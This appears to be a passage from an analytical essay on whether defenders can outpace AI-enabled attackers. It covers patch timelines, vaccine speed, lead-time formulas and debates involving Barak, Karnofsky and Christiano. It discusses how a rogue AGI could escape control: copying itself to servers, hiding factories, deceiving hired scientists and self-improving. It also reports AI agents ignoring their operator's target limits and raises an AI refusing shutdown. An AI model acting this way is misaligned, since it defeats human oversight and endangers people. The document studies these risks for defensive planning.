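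Defenders do much better when they control the software they are checking. Anthropic says its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. Open-source volunteers have to handle reports from strangers. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that messages to the security team of OpenSSL, which makes encryption software, rose from around nine a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. This duplication wastes defenders' time, but it is some evidence for Garfinkel and Dafoe's point that people with similar tools tend to find the same flaws.

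A more capable AI could also write and test the patches. Someone would still have to decide whether to accept them, and a maintainer who has seen an AI agent submit malicious code under a false name has good reason to read every line.

### How fast attackers move

Attackers usually exploit the flaws they want before most people have installed the patch. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers had newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026. On average, the first attack came three days after public disclosure.

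VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year are less alarming because they cover a different set of flaws. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that the median time to the first confirmed attack was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier. Attackers had exploited about 23 per cent of the flaws on or before the day of disclosure, when even the fastest defender might have had no patch to install.

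Repairs take longer. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Patching may also be getting slower. *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, in The Costa Rica News, cites an annual industry report in which the median time to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days.

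If organisations patch at a steady rate with a median of 87 days, only about 2 per cent are protected after three days and 5 per cent after a week. If the median were one day, seven in eight would be protected after three days. In the adjusted model, i is therefore close to zero against a fast attacker today. Following the NCSC's advice to patch within hours would raise it above a half.

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, relays the security company GreyNoise's account of an attack using AI agents. On 31 August, one person directed a few hundred agents against software that schools and offices use to manage printers. The agents exploited two flaws that had been public for four days and reached their first victim in under four hours. They went on to compromise 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.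 They ran on a cheap open-weight model and ignored their operator's list of 28 countries to avoid.

Such attacks are still uncommon. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google researchers found that the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. They saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed that year. But the number of exploited flaws rose to 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. The researchers suggest that AI may be helping attackers work out attacks from patches and announcements, in which case publishing a repair exposes everyone who has yet to install it. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8 per cent of the threat reports it tracked, and in documented cases people still chose the targets.

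So far, AI has increased the number of flaws found much more than the number exploited. That may be because criminals have few skilled people and attack only where they expect to profit. A rogue AGI trying to take over computers might exploit many flaws that criminals ignore, but this is conjecture.

### Early access for defenders

Developers can give defenders an advantage by letting them use a strong model before attackers have one. Glasswing did this for a small group of partners. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, is open to any organisation or individual that OpenAI approves. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer blocks on defensive work. This addresses the problem Hugging Face had when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on the company. Daybreak Red offers models trained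 specifically for security research.

In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its usual safeguards and 2 per cent through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI says it has used the specialised model to find over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, any of which could give an attacker more control than they should have. The company checks applicants' identities, monitors what they do and limits them to approved uses, but accepts that a model with fewer safeguards carries extra risk from misuse and misalignment.

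Governments and companies are also trying to speed up repairs. In July the American government announced Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and coordinate patches. OpenAI helped found Patch the Planet, which supports repairs to open-source software. Neither has published results comparable to the figures for Glasswing.

The advantage lasts only until attackers have a similar model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well on separate security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. AISI cautions that this does not show whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps in ability as quickly. Haigh expects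 models with Astra's cyber abilities to become openly available during 2027.

If the median time to install a patch is 87 days, about 62 per cent of organisations will have installed it after four months and about 81 per cent after seven. These figures assume that the patch exists at the start. They are also too optimistic for flaws in components that a company has taken from other people's software. In one study that IBM and Red Hat cite, half of such flaws remained after 358 days. At that rate, only a third would be gone after seven months.

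Early access also goes mainly to organisations that already have security staff. Schools, which made up half the victims of the August attack, are more likely to benefit indirectly, when their suppliers use the models and the fixes install automatically.

### Why a pathogen can outrun a vaccine

Health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time while the pathogen keeps spreading. COVID-19 provides the best recent measurements of how long each part of the response takes.

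| Stage | What happened with COVID-19 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The first known patients fell ill in early December 2019, and the Chinese authorities reported a cluster of cases on 31 December | About three weeks |
| Vaccine design | Scientists published the virus's genome around 10 January 2020, and the company Moderna had settled on its vaccine by 13 January | A few days |
| Testing | The first volunteer received a vaccine on 16 March, and Britain authorised one on 2 December | Eight and a half months |
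| Manufacture | Companies had made roughly 11 billion doses by the end of 2021 | About a year after authorisation |
| Distribution | Nearly half the world's people had received a dose by the end of October 2021 | Eleven months after authorisation |

This was very fast by historical standards, but by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Even this would be too slow by itself. If infections kept doubling every three days, they would multiply ten-billionfold in 100 days, so the virus would run out of people to infect well before the vaccine was ready. If air filters, masks and isolation lengthened the doubling time to three weeks, infections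 would grow only 27-fold. The first defence against a fast pathogen is therefore measures that slow every respiratory disease, such as Buterin's air filters and ultraviolet lamps, because they can be in place before anyone knows what the pathogen is.

AI helps least with the slowest stages of vaccine development. Design took only days in 2020, so AI can save little time there. Testing takes months because researchers have to wait to see whether volunteers fall ill or suffer side effects, and manufacture depends on factories and supplies. A very capable AI might predict a trial's results well enough to shorten it, but regulators would need evidence that its predictions were reliable.

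Preparation can save much more time. When Uganda declared an outbreak of the Sudan type of Ebola in January 2025, researchers started a vaccine trial four days later because they already had doses of an experimental vaccine. Such preparation works only for pathogens somebody has anticipated, and an attacker could choose a different one.

An engineered pathogen might be much worse than a natural one, but this is conjecture. A designer might aim for one that spreads for a long time before causing symptoms, which would lengthen the detection stage. HIV is a natural example. It spread among people for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. There is still no vaccine against it more than forty years later, so identifying a pathogen doesn't guarantee a quick vaccine.

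### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

An attacker first has to make the pathogen. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the only randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with the relevant laboratory work. They assigned 153 people with little experience to use either AI models or the internet without them, then had both groups attempt a series of tasks that resembled producing a virus.

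Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so the difference means very little. More than nine in ten failed in both groups, which shows that the AI models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists and suggests that practical skill was a serious obstacle.

But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. If AI doubled the proportion who finished, from 6.6 to about 13 per cent, a trial of this size would miss the effect roughly seven times in ten. An attacker also needs only one success, so a tool that made no difference to the typical beginner could still matter if it helped a few unusually able ones.

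AISI's results point the other way. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with access to AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI checked the plans in a laboratory. The two findings are compatible, because somebody can write a good plan and lack the skill to carry it out. AISI also says that novices given AI help in its internal studies can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, so the gap between planning and doing may be closing.

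The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with models from 2026. In cybersecurity, no model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, and by December two models could complete Zero Energy every time. Models may not have improved as fast at helping with biology, since experiments take time and depend partly on manual skill. But the trial can't show that today's models are as unhelpful as the ones it tested.

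The trial also tested beginners acting alone. A rogue AGI could hire or deceive trained scientists, and it might itself know more than any of them. That would remove much of the difficulty that stopped the participants. Using scientists would also create accomplices, suppliers and payments that defenders could notice.

### Hidden facilities and self-replicating industry

A rogue AI that killed everyone would lose the power stations, chip factories and repair crews that keep it running. If it wanted to survive, it would first need machines that could supply power, make chips and do repairs without people. This is one reason to take seriously the hidden factories Herd describes. He thinks they could build copies of themselves, so a small start might grow very quickly.

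Nobody has built an industry that reproduces itself without human workers, so any estimate of how fast one would grow is a guess. If a one-megawatt site doubled in size every year, it would take about ten years to reach a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and defenders would have years to find it. If it doubled every month, it would take about ten months, and a single missed inspection could be decisive.

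Today's supply chains favour the slower case. A factory for advanced chips costs many billions of dollars and takes years to build, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. A rogue AI would have to buy from these suppliers, which would attract attention, or find another way to make computers. Yudkowsky suggests nanotechnology, which could make ordinary factories unnecessary, but no experiment has shown that an AI could develop it in secret.

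A growing industry is also hard to hide because it needs materials and gives off heat. A facility that uses a gigawatt of electricity gives off a gigawatt of heat, which satellites can look for. A rogue AI might put its facilities underground or under the sea, or disguise them as an ordinary business with permits and customers. Disguise may be more practical, since governments expect a large data centre to use a lot of power and don't usually ask what every computer in it is doing.

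### Stopping a rogue AI by physical means

If people know which computers a rogue AI is using, they can switch those computers off. AISI stopped its agents within an hour because they were running on its own machines. A government could cut the power to a data centre in its own country almost as easily. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction list physical attacks on data centres abroad as one way a state could stop a rival's project.

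Finding the computers is harder when an AI has copied itself. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, but a single server with eight of them draws about ten kilowatts, as much as three or four electric kettles. Defenders could watch a fairly short list of sites if a dangerous AI needed a whole cluster, but if one server were enough, it could have copies in thousands of ordinary offices. The agents in the August attack got into 395 organisations with a much weaker model, though nobody has shown that they could have installed themselves there.

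Michael Vermeer (2025), writing for the research organisation RAND, examined three ways governments could respond to a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. He judged all three difficult, risky and uncertain to work.

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. An explosion at that height is in direct line of sight of only about 3 per cent of the Earth's surface, so covering the world would take dozens. Other nuclear powers might mistake the first explosion for an attack. The pulses would also damage hospitals, water supplies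 and power grids, while a copy of the AI in a shielded building might survive.

Shutting down the internet would do less permanent harm, and governments have done it within their own borders, as Egypt's did in January 2011. A worldwide shutdown, however, would require thousands of separate networks to disconnect, and some governments might refuse or act too late. Copies of the AI would keep running on the computers they were already on and could wait for the connection to return. Defenders would lose the fastest way to share warnings and distribute patches.

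Using one AI to hunt down another would do the least damage if it worked, but it requires a defending AI that people can trust with access to the world's computers. If the target were an open-weight model, anyone who had saved its parameters on a disconnected drive could restart it even after defenders had destroyed every running copy.

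## How large a head start and resource advantage the defender needs

A saved copy of a rogue AI becomes less dangerous as defending AIs improve, because the copy stays the same. If the defenders were only as strong as the copy when it was saved, but doubled in strength every four months, they would be 64 times as strong as the copy two years later. The defenders' advantage over a newly built system likewise depends on their head start, which is the time between the defending AI reaching a given level of capability and a dangerous system reaching it.

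### Turning months into strength

During a head start, defenders can develop stronger models, acquire more computing power and put protection in place before the danger arrives.

To see what stronger models are worth, suppose that AI doubles in strength every d months and that the rival follows the same path L months behind. When the rival's system appears, the defender is 2^(L/d) times as strong. With equal computing power, the defence holds if this number is at least R, the units of defensive effort needed to offset one unit of attack. The lead required, in months, is therefore

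L = d × log₂(R)

where log₂(R) is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to R.

| Required ratio (R) | Lead needed if d is 3 months | If d is 4 months | If d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 20 | 13 months | 17 months | 30 months |
| 100 | 20 months | 27 months | 47 months |

If the doubling time d is four months, a one-year head start makes the first laboratory's AGI eight times as strong as the newcomer. That is enough if R, the strength ratio the defender needs, is 5, but not if it is 20.

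Extra computing power shortens the lead a defender needs to d × log₂(R/k), where k is the ratio of the defender's computing power to the rogue's. In the earlier case, a defender with ten times the rogue's resources and an R of 50 was short by a factor of five. A nine-month lead would make up the difference. But if the AGIs of all five laboratories behind the first went rogue together, each with as much computing power as the defender, the defender's advantage would be divided by five, from 8 to 1.6.

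The time needed to prepare defences sets a separate minimum for the lead. Suppose the best protection against a new pathogen is an air filter in every public building, and installing them takes 18 months. A year's lead is then too short, however strong the defending AI is. Faster AI progress doesn't help much. If d fell from four months to two, a six-month lead would multiply the defender's strength by 8 instead of 2.8, but builders would still have only six months to install the filters.

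### Why task length is a crude measure

Researchers usually measure the pace of AI progress by the longest tasks an AI can complete about half the time, with length defined as how long a skilled person would need. This length has plausibly been doubling every four months recently, but an AI that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as strong in a conflict.

If strength grew only with the square root of task length, it would double every eight months, and an R of 5 would require a lead of 19 months instead of nine. If strength grew with the square of task length, a lead of less than five months would be enough.

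Strength may also increase in jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed AISI's Zero Energy simulation, while GPT-6 Astra completed it every time. The newer model's lead would matter very little against a network that both models could break into, or that neither could.

A success rate of one half may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but a guard who stops only half of all attacks is nearly useless. The tasks also lack an opponent who changes plans in response, as the other side would in a conflict.

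### How long actual leads are

The best evidence about leads compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation, collects its estimates of the lead in *Open-weight models*. It bases them mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The last column of the table below assumes that strength doubles every four months.

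| What the estimate compares | Published | Open-weight lag | Advantage of the closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months | 2 times |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 3.4 times |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 2.8 to 3.4 times |

The four-month lag is an average since January 2026. It corresponds to 8 points on the index, a difference Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

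AISI gives a range because the lag depends on the task. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow security tasks, but on longer simulated attacks, which most resemble real ones, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from seven months earlier. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is at the upper end of AISI's range.

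None of these leads reaches the nine months needed for an R of 5. The defenders may have a larger advantage than the table shows, because a company can use a model internally before releasing it and has far more computing power than most people who download one. But the table leaves out rival laboratories with closed models, which could be only weeks behind.

Attackers can also learn from the leader's defensive work. In a report published on 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, so the model didn't have to discover the flaws. A defender with the best model may find a flaw months before anyone else, but once the fix is public, the rest of its lead gives little protection until users have the update.

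The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a dispute about who benefits when the lag is short. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. He argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. Both could be right, since a hospital with a good model still needs time to change its systems.

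The number of possible attackers also grows over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models within a year. If that pattern held for AGI, many people could run a system as capable as the first laboratory's original one within a year, though the laboratory's newest system would by then be stronger.

### Why the leader usually gets there first

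Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why dangerous abilities spread even while the leader stays ahead. Chips become cheaper and algorithms need less computation, so each dollar buys better performance every year. This has two effects:

- **The access effect.** A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it.
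- **The performance effect.** A given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead.

Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and a model above a certain level of performance can break into hospital networks. The large company reaches that level first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large company has a much better model and has had years to find and repair the flaws that the individual's model could exploit.

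When everyone has to train their own model, developers with less money can reach AGI years after the leader. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. If the cost of AGI fell at the same rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would get there about three and a half years later.

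Open-weight models trail by months instead of years because well-funded developers train them and then give them away. Theft also shortens the lead. If someone stole the first laboratory's parameters the day it finished training, the laboratory would have no lead in capability, although it might still have more computers.

Other trends lengthen the lead. Large companies have increased their spending faster than everyone else. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Large companies also keep more of their methods secret than they used to. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023.

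A head start helps only if the developer knows what its model can do. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss a dangerous ability if they don't test for it, and that it might then be discovered only after malicious users also have the model. A developer that spends time on safety may also lose some of its lead.

Some dangerous abilities may appear first in smaller models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, required about a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-3. If a biological tool that could help design a weapon needed equally little computing power, a small laboratory might build it first, and the leading AI company would have no head start.

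### Ceilings and fields that favour attack

A lead is worth less if performance approaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spends heavily on a better program gains almost nothing. The access effect continues after the leader reaches the ceiling, so everybody else catches up.

In the formula, a ceiling on skill stops the defender's strength from growing as 2^(L/d). Suppose the first laboratory's AGI reaches the ceiling at some task, and the fifth laboratory's reaches it a year later. From then on, the two are equally good at the task, and the defence holds only if the first laboratory can run at least R times as many copies. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large company could still run substantially more copies.

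Whether a ceiling leads to disaster therefore depends on R. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, R falls to about 1 once both sides can find every flaw, so a defender who has reached the ceiling needs only enough lead time to install patches. In biology, both sides might reach a ceiling at which designing a poison is still much easier than designing a cure.

Pilz and colleagues think this could happen even without a ceiling, because a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker one. If R is 1,000 and d is four months, the defender needs a lead of 40 months, but no lead is long enough if no cure exists.

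The time may still be useful if defenders spend it on something other than a cure. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from making a pathogen even if AI had told them how. They also think governments may have to restrict the spread of models whose abilities heavily favour attack. None of these measures requires a defending AI to defeat an attacking one.

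### If AI speeds up its own development

So far we have assumed that both sides improve at the same constant rate. Pilz and colleagues mention in a footnote that a leading company could use its AI to research chips and algorithms, which would improve its next AI and widen its lead.

For example, suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before. The fifth laboratory starts a year after the first and follows exactly the same path. It always remains a year behind, but that year becomes worth more and more:

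| Time since the first laboratory started | Its advantage over the fifth laboratory |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | 40 times |
| 2½ years | 180 times |

If progress accelerated in this way, a short lead could soon overcome a fairly high R, or give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. On these assumptions, the first laboratory's AGI would become infinitely strong after 40 months, which is impossible. Shortages of chips or electricity, or a ceiling on performance, would stop the acceleration well before then.

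Self-improvement could also erase a lead if only the rogue AI used it freely. The first laboratory might refuse to let its AGI redesign itself, because each redesign could damage the AGI's alignment. Its AGI would then keep doubling in strength every four months. If the fifth laboratory's rogue AGI redesigned itself without checks and doubled every month, it would catch up within four months of appearing, despite starting with an eighth of the defender's strength. If R were 5, the defence would fail in less than a month.

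A rogue AGI with only a few stolen computers would probably struggle to improve itself, since AI research requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. Nobody knows how much faster the research would go if AI did all of it. But a defender that expects a rogue to improve itself should act early in the rogue's growth, when the defender's lead is most useful.

### Barak's case for surviving an unaligned superintelligence

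Defenders could also make up for a short lead with a large advantage in resources. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence as long as aligned systems have far more resources. He expects AI to make attackers more effective, but not infinitely so, and therefore expects a large enough advantage to keep the peace as it does today.

Barak doubts that a lack of intelligence usually holds attackers back. He thinks better intelligence would often have helped the defenders more in successful large attacks. He also thinks that Japan in 1941 and the terrorists of 11 September 2001 might not have attacked if they had been better at predicting the results, which mostly did not serve their aims. This is some comfort about a rogue AI that would lose a war, because it would probably realise this and not start one, but not about one that could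 correctly calculate that it would win.

He expects the damage from an attack to rise with effort along an S-shaped curve, so that killing the last few people would take an enormous effort. But a rogue AI doesn't need to kill everybody to take over. If it controlled 1 per cent of the world's resources and destroyed 99.5 per cent of everyone else's without losing any of its own, it would control about two thirds of what was left and could defeat the survivors later.

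Barak also rejects Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that at some level of technology civilisation will be devastated by default. He thinks that as long as aligned superintelligences dominate, they will discover each dangerous technology first and leave people time to prepare. One of his examples of such a technology is a cheaper way of enriching uranium with lasers.

The argument is much stronger for one technology than for many. If aligned systems do 90 per cent of the world's research and each discovery is equally likely to come from any unit of research, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding a given danger first. With 20 dangers, they would have only a 12 per cent chance of finding all of them first. If they did 99 per cent of the research, that chance would be 82 per cent. Even then, they would need enough time after each discovery to build a defence, and several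 dangers might appear within a few years.

Barak cites the harsh COVID-19 restrictions as evidence that governments can act quickly. Governments did more than many people expected, but the restrictions cost far more than releasing a virus would, and they worked partly because enough people could keep farms, hospitals and power stations running. Staying at home would also do little against an engineered organism that lived in the soil and destroyed crops.

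Aligned systems might also have fewer resources than people believe. Suppose people think that aligned systems control 90 per cent of the world's computing power and rogue systems control 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one. If a third of the supposedly aligned systems join the rogues, the split becomes 60 to 40, and the ratio falls to 1.5 to one. The drop is this large because each defection both weakens the defence and strengthens the attack.

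Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that spreading AI across many companies and governments doesn't help if the AIs all have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with each other. The balance of power then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

Karnofsky estimates that a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, or about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The estimate assumes that such a system arrives around 2036 and costs far more to train than to run. If it is roughly right, a rogue AI that controlled its developer's data centre would be much more formidable than present-day North Korea.

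### Whether aligned systems would keep their share

A resource advantage also has to last. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to expect that it would. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people, helped by aligned AI, control the other 99. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI, and each could use the same methods to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should do as well as the unaligned AI on average, so people should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

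The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, people with similar resources have a strategy that gains them as much influence, and they can decide later how to use that influence. Their own AIs can find good strategies by the same kind of reasoning, so they don't have to spy on the unaligned AI. For example, if buying robot factories is the quickest way to grow, aligned AIs can buy them too and put the profits in their owners' accounts.

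Christiano lists eleven ways this could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure of alignment itself, because people can't copy a strategy that begins with building a very capable AI if every such AI turns against them. Several of the others would favour an unaligned AI even after people had solved alignment:

- **People are fragile.** An AI that doesn't need people can threaten them with an engineered plague, although it may depend on vulnerable machines itself.
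- **People can be persuaded.** An AI that does what its owner wants becomes dangerous if somebody manipulates the owner.
- **A minority can make threats.** A group with 1 per cent of the resources might demand half the world in return for not destroying it, and the majority could not usefully copy this.
- **People want other things.** If people devoted only a tenth of their resources to long-term influence and the AI devoted all of its own, its share of that influence could rise from 1 to about 9 per cent.

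Christiano concludes that the assumption is not strictly true but a good enough approximation to work with. He adds that a majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority, because it can stop the minority instead. But whether it can do so depends on R. If one unit of attack could undo a hundred units of defence, a majority with 99 per cent of the resources would have slightly too few to stop the minority.

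The researcher Rohin Shah agreed that people would probably keep their 99 per cent of resources if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves. He was less sure how they would get into that position, because he mostly worried about cases where people deploy unaligned AIs without solving alignment and those AIs acquire most of the resources. The assumption that people start with 99 per cent is therefore more useful if only the fifth of the five laboratories builds a rogue AI than if all five do.

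Wei Dai, a computer scientist who discussed the post with Christiano, saw a conflict between keeping people in control and keeping up with an unaligned AI. He compared it to playing chess against a superhuman AI. A player may see that the opponent is gaining better positions but be unable to stop it unless he lets his own AI choose every move. An AI that followed its user's ideas about strategy would follow the mistaken ones too, and an unaligned AI could exploit them.

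Christiano replied that the user would ask the AI to gain influence and make sure that the user stayed in control of it, rather than give detailed instructions such as "start a car company". Dai objected that this was much broader than the modest, short-term requests Christiano had described when arguing that such an AI would be safe. Christiano explained that he meant what the user would want after careful reflection. Dai then worried that an AI could refuse to be switched off because it believed, perhaps wrongly, that on reflection its user would want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that developers might need to enforce corrigibility separately for this reason.

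Dai also questioned whether people could safely gather influence first and decide how to use it later. They might have to make some important choices early, before the AIs had done much of the thinking needed to compete. If so, people who postponed those choices would lose something valuable even if they kept their share of the resources.

Any effectiveness the defender loses by keeping its AI under human control can be expressed as months of lead. If human supervision made an aligned AI half as effective as an unaligned one with the same computing power, the defender would need one more doubling to compensate. With d at four months, that would take the whole average lead that Epoch AI found in May 2026. If supervision made the aligned AI a tenth as effective, the defender would need about 13 months, slightly more than the first laboratory's entire head start.
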